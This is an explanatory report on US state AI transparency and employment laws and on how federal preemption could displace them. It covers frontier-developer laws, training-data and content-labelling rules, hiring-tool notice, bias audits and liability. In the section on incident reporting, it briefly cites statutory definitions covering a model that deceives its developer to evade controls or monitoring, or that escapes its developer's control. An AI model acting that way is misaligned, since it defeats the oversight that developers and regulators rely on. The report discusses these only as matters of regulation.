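# State AI laws on transparency and work in the United States, and how they shape or give way to federal law

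## How state and federal law divide the work of regulating AI

The states have written most of the US law specific to AI. Some state laws require companies that build AI systems to publish safety information. Others limit what software may do when it helps employers judge job applicants and workers, or require employers to tell those people when such software is used. Many more concern chatbots, health insurers or faked images. Congress has passed no general AI statute. Its members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no approach had consensus support and that the president still opposed regulation.

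States can lead in regulating AI only as long as Congress allows it. The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so federal law displaces state law where the two conflict. This is called preemption. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) explain in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, that Congress can say outright that it is displacing state law (express preemption), or courts can infer this from the rest of what Congress did.

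### One state rule, four federal statutes

A hypothetical state law requires any company that releases a large AI model to publish a summary of its safety tests on the day of release. Whether the law stays in force depends on what Congress does next.

If Congress passed an AI statute saying "No state may enforce a law related to the disclosure of AI safety tests," state disclosure rules would be displaced even if the federal statute required no disclosure of its own. This is called express preemption. Any remaining dispute would be over how much state law the clause covers, which the Supreme Court decides by reading the wording closely. The phrase "related to" is broad. A 1978 federal statute bars state laws "related to" the prices, routes and services of airlines, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Court held that the phrase stopped states from policing how airlines advertised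 their fares. The word "covering" is much narrower. States may regulate railroad safety until a federal rule covers the same subject. In a case about a collision at a crossing, the Court held that this barred a claim that the train was going too fast, because federal speed limits existed, but not a claim about inadequate warning devices.

Now suppose the federal statute has no such line, but forbids developers to publish the results of biological-weapons tests without a federal agency's permission, while the state requires those results in the summary. A developer cannot obey both laws, so the state rule gives way. Lawyers call this impossibility preemption, one of two forms of conflict preemption. As Adkins and colleagues explain, the Court has not saved a state law on the grounds that a company could ask the agency for permission or keep its product off the market, so "impossible" has a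 broader meaning here than in ordinary speech.

The other form of conflict is obstacle preemption. Suppose Congress sets up a confidential channel for developers to give an agency detailed test results. A developer could use the channel and also publish the summary a state requires, but a court might still find that compulsory publication makes developers less frank with the agency and so defeats Congress's purpose. Of the preemption tests, this one leaves the most to judgment, because a judge has to decide both what Congress wanted and how much the state rule interferes. Justice Clarence Thomas has rejected the whole doctrine as inconsistent with the Constitution.

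Finally, Congress might regulate a field so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. If a federal agency licensed large models, set their tests, inspected the laboratories and decided what the public could see, a state rule could be preempted even if it were consistent with that scheme. The Supreme Court has found that federal law occupies the fields of nuclear safety, the registration of foreign nationals and locomotive equipment. No comparable federal scheme exists for AI.

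Each of these routes begins with a federal statute or a regulation based on one, and the Court treats the purpose of Congress as the "ultimate touchstone" in preemption cases. In areas that states have long governed, such as public health and safety, the Court has often presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless that purpose was "clear and manifest". But it has decided several preemption cases without mentioning this presumption, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply where a statute contains an express preemption clause.

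A state AI law remains in force until a court blocks it. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026), Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, advised companies to keep complying until a district court issues an injunction.

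### Floors, ceilings and the sentence between them

Congress can also regulate a subject and leave the states a share of it. A federal floor is a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws standing. A federal ceiling forbids the states to require more. The difference can come down to one sentence. Start with an invented federal duty:

> A developer shall publish a summary of its safety tests within 30 days of releasing a model.

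Then add this:

> Nothing in this Act affects a state law that gives the public greater protection.

The state's release-day rule survives, since it asks for the same summary a month sooner. The federal duty is a floor, and the added sentence is a savings clause, a passage in a federal law that lists the state laws it leaves alone. Now take that sentence out and put this one in its place:

> No state may impose a disclosure requirement in addition to, or different than, those in this Act.

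The release-day rule is void, even though any developer could comply with both state and federal law by publishing on the day of release. The federal duty has become a ceiling on what states can require, though its wording has not changed.

Existing federal statutes use this wording, and the Supreme Court reads it literally. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the federal meat inspection statute contained the phrase, and California had added stricter rules of its own for slaughterhouses. The Court struck down California's rules because they went beyond the federal ones, even though slaughterhouses could have followed both. Under a statute with this wording, a state may still keep a requirement that matches the federal one and, unless the statute indicates otherwise, let injured people sue for damages over violations, even where federal law gives them no such right.

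Savings clauses protect state law less reliably than their text suggests. Their effect depends heavily on their exact wording, according to a guide from Duke University (2022), and express language about preemption does not rule out implied preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules displaced injury claims that the statute's own preemption clause did not reach. Even if Congress writes an AI bill as a minimum standard that states may exceed, a judge may later find that a stricter state law obstructs the bill's purpose.

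A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing laws on a subject for a set period, with or without a federal rule to replace them. The best-known example is section 43201(c) of the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The text, reproduced in Hung (2026), *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Senate removed the section by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again in November 2025.

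Hung thinks the ban strained the constitutional limits on preemption because it was so broad and provided no federal oversight to replace the state oversight it removed. The airline statute is an awkward precedent for that argument. Congress also chose to leave that market mostly alone and barred the states from regulating it, and the Court has enforced the bar. But airline fares, routes and services are a much smaller field than every automated decision system in the country, so Hung's objection to the ban's breadth is stronger than the objection to the lack of a federal substitute.

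### Developers and deployers

State AI laws apply to companies that build or train AI systems, called developers, and companies that use them on people, called deployers. An employer that uses AI software to rank job applications is a deployer. A technology firm that screens its own applicants with its own model is both.

A transparency duty requires a company to disclose information to the public, a regulator or the person affected, while a workplace duty governs how an employer treats workers and applicants. The two overlap because a workplace duty may include a notice, but it can also forbid a discriminatory result or require the employer to test the tool. The clearest transparency duties for developers are in the laws of California, New York and Illinois on frontier models, the general AI models that take the most computing power to train. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the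 Frontier* (2026) groups those laws around published safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law, the RAISE Act, dates from December 2025, and the state narrowed it in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). Illinois has also amended its Human Rights Act to cover employers' use of AI.

Whether a state law counts as regulating AI development may decide whether it survives a federal statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would preempt some state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The bill would preempt state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Such a bill would clearly threaten a law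 about frontier developers and probably spare one about hiring. A law requiring sellers of hiring software to give customers the results of bias tests is harder to classify, because it could be seen as regulating either development or employment.

States themselves have been moving away from broad AI laws. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) describes legislators returning with narrower bills after governors vetoed or derailed broad ones, including some that tried to hold developers responsible for bias. Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination was the model for the broad approach, and the state cut it back heavily in 2026.

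### How many laws, and when

There is no official register of state AI laws, and counts differ by source. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, counted 99 in 2024. Its review, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, puts the 2025 total at 144, out of 1,208 bills, though S&P Global cites MultiState's figure as 145. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University counted 159 for 2025.

The best figure for 2026 covers only the first half of the year. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, gives the New York University center's count of 109 AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have put some legislatures off, but found no simple pattern by party or by the amount of federal broadband money that the executive order had put at risk.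 The full-year total will be higher than 109. California had enacted nothing by July and has since passed several bills on chatbots and digital replicas. Companies complain less about the number of laws than about their variety, which critics call a patchwork. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, warns in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations.

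The main steps so far, with the January 2026 dates from Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025):

- August 2019: Illinois enacts a law on employers' use of AI to analyze video interviews.
- May 2024: Colorado enacts its broad law against algorithmic discrimination.
- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop the ten-year moratorium.
- September 2025: California enacts the first state law on frontier developers.
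- December 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, and New York enacts the RAISE Act.
- January 2026: Illinois's amended Human Rights Act and Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act take effect.
- June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan propose three years of preemption.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts a frontier law that requires outside audits.
- December 2026: Congress still has no general AI statute on the books.

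Few people in this dispute defend the present arrangement as permanent, and they propose three alternatives. Some would let the states lead. Among them is the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Others want one national rule. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, presents the case for the technology industry, whose trade association blames inconsistent state laws for higher costs and legal uncertainty. Still others want a federal floor, a national minimum set by Congress that any state could exceed.

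## What the states require AI developers to disclose

The three state laws on frontier models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) and Illinois's SB 315. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), traces all three to the same regulatory template, and long stretches of their texts match word for word. Each law requires developers to publish how they handle the worst risks and to report certain accidents to the state, but none sets a safety standard that a model must meet.

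### Who must comply

All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a company or other person that has trained, or started to train, a general AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Later training on the same model counts toward the total. New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build products on someone else's model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and the near-identical definitions in the other two states also exclude them.

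The civil penalties and most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A startup that trains a frontier model on investors' money must still publish a short report at release and tell the state about serious accidents, but the main penalty clause in each law does not apply if it fails to do so.

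The published safety documents concern only "catastrophic risk". The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws do not cover biased hiring tools or chatbots that harm users one at a time.

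### What developers publish

The central document is the "frontier AI framework", which a large developer must write, publish on its website and follow. The enacted text of the California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework to cover. They include the thresholds at which the company treats a model's abilities as a possible catastrophic risk, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers learned in training that make a model work). The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

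California does not judge whether a framework is any good. Its legislature left the content to the companies, requiring a developer to explain "whether and how" it manages these risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis of the final bill. But a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. The attorney general can enforce a company's promise to get an outside review before every release, while a promise to "consider" outside review commits the company to very little. The rules therefore place the most constraints on the developers that commit to the most. New York's wording may reduce this problem a little. A California framework must describe how the company "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe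 "in detail" how the company "handles" each one.

The other public document is a transparency report, due when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer's report must give its website, a contact, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include the report in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already tend to publish with a model.

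A developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the laws excuse a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time.

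A model can be dangerous inside the company months before release, for instance if it gets around its developer's controls. California and New York therefore require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. California lets developers choose a different reasonable schedule and notify the state, whereas New York's regulator must agree to the change. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

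### Incidents, whistleblowers and audits

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control over a frontier model or unauthorized access to its weights if either causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is the only incident that counts without anyone being harmed. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

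| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers |
| Report at release | All frontier developers; more from large ones | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
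| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
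| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with a right to sue | None in the act | Yes, without a right to sue under the act |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |

The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. California forbids a developer to punish such an employee for telling the authorities or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation,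 and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Illinois kept the ban and the channel but dropped the provisions on lawsuits, although its general whistleblower statute still applies. California's new section does not protect contractors, including outside testers hired to probe a model for weaknesses, who are among the people most likely to find a problem.

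Illinois goes furthest on audits. From January 2028, the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls and reports whether it has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Because the audit mostly measures a company against its own framework, a developer with a weak framework can get a clean audit. The audit still gives outsiders some check on whether a company follows its published commitments, which they otherwise have to take largely on trust.

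### If someone steals the weights

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue offers its frontier model in all three states. On Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that intruders have copied the model's weights.

The company does not have to file an incident report anywhere. Nobody has died or been hurt, so the theft is not yet a critical safety incident in any of the three states, however dangerous the model may be in the thieves' hands. But the company's framework must describe how it secures unreleased weights. If the stolen weights were unreleased and the company neglected precautions it had published, it has broken its framework and could face a penalty. It also cannot mislead the public about any catastrophic risk the theft has created.

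At 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March the company learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital's computers and that a patient died because of it. Now it has a reportable incident, and these deadlines:

- **Tuesday 9 March, 9 a.m.** If the thieves look likely to strike again, the company must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule is the same in all three states.
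- **Thursday 11 March, 9 a.m.** Reports are due at the New York office, and in Illinois at both the Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general's office.
- **Tuesday 23 March.** The California report is due. The company files it through the Office of Emergency Services portal, which the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to.

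Each report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description, and the company can amend it later. All three states exempt the reports from public-records laws, so the public will not see them. California's emergency office is to publish anonymized, combined figures every year from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's from January 2029. If the company missed all three states' deadlines and had no earlier violations, the penalties could total $3 million, or 0.15 percent of its annual revenue.

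### How the text moved from state to state

The gap in that example arose as the states cut back their bills. An earlier version of SB 53 covered some incidents that had caused no harm, and the New York bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 listed the theft of model weights as a safety incident in its own right, according to the National Law Review. The states later removed both provisions.

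The first bill to be cut back was California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that passed the same computing threshold as SB 53 and cost more than $100 million to train, and it went well beyond disclosure. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut the whole system down, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would also have created a state board to issue guidance, required outside audits, and made operators of large computing clusters check what their customers were training. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the first penalty could have been $20 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

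Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. But he also accepted in his veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He then commissioned a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their June 2025 report emphasized transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

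Wiener's SB 53 followed much of that advice, but the legislature narrowed it sharply in the final weeks. According to the committee analysis, lawmakers dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several kinds of incident to those that had already caused harm. At least one change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths, the figure in an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final law.

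SB 53 does not resolve Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, because it still singles out models by computing power. It also adds a test based on company size, which the governor's own experts had advised against because a small firm can build a powerful model, citing China's DeepSeek. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised the same objection to the bill. A likelier reason Newsom could sign SB 53 is that, unlike SB 1047, it cannot stop a model's release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, backed SB 53, arguing that it put practices the company already followed into law and that competition might otherwise push laboratories to cut back on safety work and disclosure. The business groups also objected to a $1 million penalty for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, but the final law has no such grace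 period.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, and New York nearly adopted its full text. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was a different kind of law. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it required developers to safeguard against unreasonable risk and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with California's exact wording, but legislators negotiated some of their own provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 on the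 understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

The amendment replaced the first act's operative article. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that California's coverage test took the place of the old threshold of $100 million in computing costs. The amendment also removed the whistleblower section but kept the 72-hour deadline and the higher penalty for repeat violations. Unlike SB 53, it created a permanent regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must jointly fund the office and file a statement with it naming their main owners and contacts. The office could matter more in the long run than New York's shorter deadline, because it can add requirements without new legislation.

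Illinois drew on both the California and New York laws. A bill from February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), or SB 3312, followed California's SB 53 so closely that it included a public computing cluster called ILCompute, after SB 53's CalCompute. A House bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, proposed outside audits and also covered large chatbot companies. SB 315 has SB 3312's title and also requires outside audits, but it leaves out the computing cluster. Its definitions and framework come from California, and its 72-hour deadline, registration statement and $3 million penalty match New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine counts the internal whistleblower channel and the ban on local AI rules among the law's distinctive features, but SB 53 has versions of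 both. The audit requirement is new. California's legislature had removed one from SB 53, and Illinois's starts two years earlier than that one would have.

Illinois's SB 315 passed with votes from both parties and the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* (2026). At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker presented it as a substitute for the law that Congress and the president should have passed, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

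The three laws also leave room for such a federal law. California and New York may each designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer that follows it then satisfies the state's reporting duty, though New York still requires copies of the reports. In Illinois, compliance with a federal rule can satisfy the entire act, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. A developer could then follow one set of rules nationwide, as long as Congress did not make them weaker than the states' rules. Some federal bills borrow the same definitions. California and Illinois both forbid local governments to pass their own rules on frontier models.

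### Training data and labels on AI content

California has two older disclosure laws that reach far more companies than SB 53 does. Both date from 2024.

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video, to post a high-level summary of their training data. It covers any such system released since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, with no computing or revenue threshold. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies again before each new release or substantial modification. The summary must name the sources or owners of the datasets and give their approximate size. It must also disclose whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data and whether it used synthetic data (data that another program generated). The law exempts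 systems whose only purpose is security or the operation of aircraft, and defense systems available only to the federal government.

AB 2013 requires "high-level" disclosure, so an author who wants to know whether a company trained on a particular novel may learn only that the datasets include copyrighted books. The law sets no penalty of its own, but Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block it.

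SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, regulates the output of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It covers only images, video and audio, so chatbot text needs no label. The provider must place a hidden marker in all covered content, identifying the company, the system and the time of creation. It must also let users add a visible label and offer the public a free tool for checking whether a file came from its system. Companies that license the system must preserve its ability to add the hidden marker, and the provider must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that they have disabled it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

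AB 853, an October 2025 amendment, delayed SB 942's start from January to 2 August 2026 and extended the scheme to companies that do not make AI systems. From 2027, large social media sites, search engines and similar platforms must detect the markers and show users what they reveal about a file's origin. Sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer models that do not add the markers. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must also let buyers mark genuine recordings. These additions address a weakness in the original law, which left people who saw a faked video online to download the file and test it for a hidden marker themselves.

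### Texas and Massachusetts

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149, or TRAIGA) places no general duty on AI developers to publish anything. Its disclosure rules apply mainly to public bodies and health care. A government agency that offers an AI system to interact with consumers must tell each of them, before or during the interaction, that they are dealing with AI, even if that would be obvious. The notice must be in plain language and can be given through a link to a separate web page. A health care provider that uses AI in a service or treatment must tell the patient or the patient's representative no later than the day the service or treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

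The act defines a consumer as a Texas resident acting as an individual or for a household, excluding people acting in a commercial or employment context. It therefore requires notice when a Texan asks a state agency's chatbot about renewing a license, but not when the same person applies for a job at a private company that uses AI to rank applicants. The first version, HB 1709 of December 2024, would have imposed reporting and notice duties similar to those in Colorado's law on private developers and deployers of high-risk systems, but legislators abandoned that approach.

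After a complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand that a developer provide a high-level description of a system's purpose, the data used to train it, its inputs and outputs, its known limitations and how the company monitors it after release. The company has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. A Texas developer may never have to disclose anything if no one complains, whereas California's SB 53 requires developers to publish information before anything has gone wrong.

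Massachusetts had no frontier law when Illinois became the third state to enact one in July 2026. A Senate bill sponsored by Barry Finegold would regulate the safety of the largest models, and others filed for the 2025–2026 session would require labels on AI-generated content or notice to consumers that they are talking to a chatbot. Two bills on election advertising got further, passing the House in February 2026 and going to the Senate. One would require campaigns to disclose AI-generated content in their ads, and the other would ban deceptive fakes of candidates shortly before an election.

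Formal sittings for the two-year session ended on 31 July 2026. Since then, bills have normally been able to advance only in informal sittings, where a single member's objection can stop them. Bills that have not become law when the new legislature convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to file them again.

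## What the states require of employers who use AI to hire, manage and fire

Laws on automated decision tools, such as software that ranks job applicants or flags slow workers, reach many more companies than the frontier laws do, because almost any business can buy such a tool but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Most of the duties fall on the employer that uses a tool, not the firm that built it. Some laws make employers tell people about a tool, while others make them test it for bias, hold them liable for discriminatory results, or require a human to check its output before anyone loses a job. California has rules touching on all of these, enforced by three state agencies. Texas's only rule for private employers is a rule against discrimination.

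### Notice

Illinois has regulated AI in hiring since it passed the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act in 2019, as Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* recounts. An employer that uses AI to analyze applicants' video interviews must tell them so, explain how the technology works and get their consent first, according to JD Supra's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations*. The act also restricts who may see the recordings and lets applicants have them deleted within 30 days of asking. Under a later amendment, an employer that relies solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of those it chose and those it passed over. The act sets no penalty, and it covers only video, so it doesn't apply to software that reads résumés.

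HB 3773, which Illinois enacted in 2024, covers much more. It amended the state's Human Rights Act and took effect on 1 January 2026. Employers must give notice if they use AI for recruitment, hiring, promotion, selection for training, discipline, discharge or the terms of employment. The legislature did not specify the notice's content or form, as Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* (2026) points out, and left both to the state's human rights department.

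The Illinois Department of Human Rights published draft rules on 15 May 2026. Its *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026) defined "use" as any instance in which an AI system's output "influences or facilitates" an employment decision. Employers would have had to give notice of software that screens résumés for particular terms, games that measure reaction time, programs that analyze a candidate's face or voice, job advertisements aimed at selected groups, and productivity monitoring that feeds into discipline. They would not have had to give notice for using AI to design a job posting, or for spreadsheets, spam filters and other software that infers nothing relevant to the decision. The employer's notice would have described how the employer uses the technology and what kinds of data go into its decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment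 Decisions* (2026). Employers would have had to keep their notices, and records of their AI use, for three years. The department listed the rules' cost as unknown but did not expect it to be substantial.

The Illinois Department of Human Rights withdrew the draft rules on 2 June, before any of them took effect. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) had invited comments until 29 June and announced a hearing for 10 June. The duty in the statute remains and applies to any employer with at least one employee in Illinois, according to Burke Law's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Withdraws Proposed AI in Employment Rules* (2026), which counts general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude among the tools that can trigger it.

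Suppose a recruiter in Chicago pastes 40 résumés into a chatbot, asks for summaries and then picks five people to interview. Under the draft rules, the employer would clearly have owed all 40 applicants a notice, since the summaries influenced the choice. Under the statute alone, it probably owes them one too, but nobody has settled whether a line on the careers page is enough, or whether applicants must see it before the recruiter opens the chatbot. It is also a little uncertain whether the statute covers applicants, because HB 3773 requires notice to "an employee" and the draft rules added prospective employees. Burke Law takes the statute to cover applicants already, which seems right, because the same subsection covers recruitment and hiring and would have very little effect there if it protected only current employees.

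Colorado and Connecticut have also passed laws that require employers to give notice. Connecticut's is SB 5, and Colorado's is SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the state's broad 2024 act.

### Bias audits

Knowing that an employer uses an automated tool does not tell an applicant whether the tool is fair. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, tries to address this by requiring bias audits. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and, at least ten business days before using the tool, tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which characteristics it assesses.

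The core of the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group. Suppose an employer's software screens 300 men and 200 women, and advances 90 of the men and 40 of the women to an interview:

- Men: 90 ÷ 300 = 30 percent
- Women: 40 ÷ 200 = 20 percent
- Impact ratio for women: 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67

So women advanced at two-thirds the rate of men. The auditor makes the same calculation for each racial and ethnic category, and for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity, because a tool can select women overall and Black applicants overall at about the same rates as other applicants and still pass over Black women. If the tool scores people instead of just selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The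 law does not require testing for age or disability bias.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The employer in the example must publish the 0.67 but can then keep using the tool. The familiar four-fifths benchmark comes from 1978 federal guidelines, under which enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the top group's as evidence of adverse impact. To meet that benchmark, the tool would have had to advance 48 women instead of 40.

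A low ratio can also be bad luck, especially when the numbers are small, so courts ask whether chance could explain the gap. Here the software advanced 130 of 500 people, or 26 percent. At that rate, 52 of the 200 women would have advanced. Only 40 did, about 2.5 standard deviations fewer, and the Supreme Court has said that chance becomes a suspect explanation beyond two or three standard deviations. An employer that screened only 30 men and 20 women, with the same percentages advancing, would publish the same 0.67 ratio, but the evidence against chance would be much weaker.

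The bigger weakness is the definition of a covered tool. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. An employer that gives the software's score and a manager's rating equal weight does not need an audit, even if the score decides many cases in practice. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered and do not have to tell anyone, which is one reason so few audits have been published. Fines start at $500 and rise to as much as $1,500 for later violations, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

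### Liability for a biased tool

Local Law 144 does not penalize an employer for a published impact ratio of 0.67. Whether the ratio leads to liability depends on other laws, and the states that have addressed AI directly differ on what a plaintiff or prosecutor must prove.

In Illinois, the numbers could be enough to start a case. HB 3773 forbids an employer to use AI that "has the effect" of subjecting employees to discrimination, so nobody has to show that the company meant to disadvantage women. It also bans the use of zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic, since in a segregated city a home address can stand in for race. It does not require an employer to test a tool beforehand, as Foley & Lardner notes, and it sets no threshold for how large a gap is too large. One of the 160 women who did not advance could file a charge with the state or sue in circuit court, because the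 act's existing enforcement routes apply, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*. The employer's best defense would probably be that the tool measures something the job needs. HB 3773 does not mention that defense, but federal discrimination law does. Illinois courts often look to federal cases when they interpret the state act, though they may not do so here.

In Texas the same numbers would not be enough to prove a violation of TRAIGA, the state's AI act. The act forbids developing or deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully, as Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be...Texas* explained when the bill passed, and under its text a disparate impact alone is not enough to show intent. The state would need other evidence of intent, such as an email showing that a manager chose the software because it screened out women. Evidence that the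 company knew about the gap and kept the tool might not be enough. In federal constitutional cases the Supreme Court has required proof that a decision-maker acted because of the effect on women, not merely in spite of it, and Texas courts could read the act the same way.

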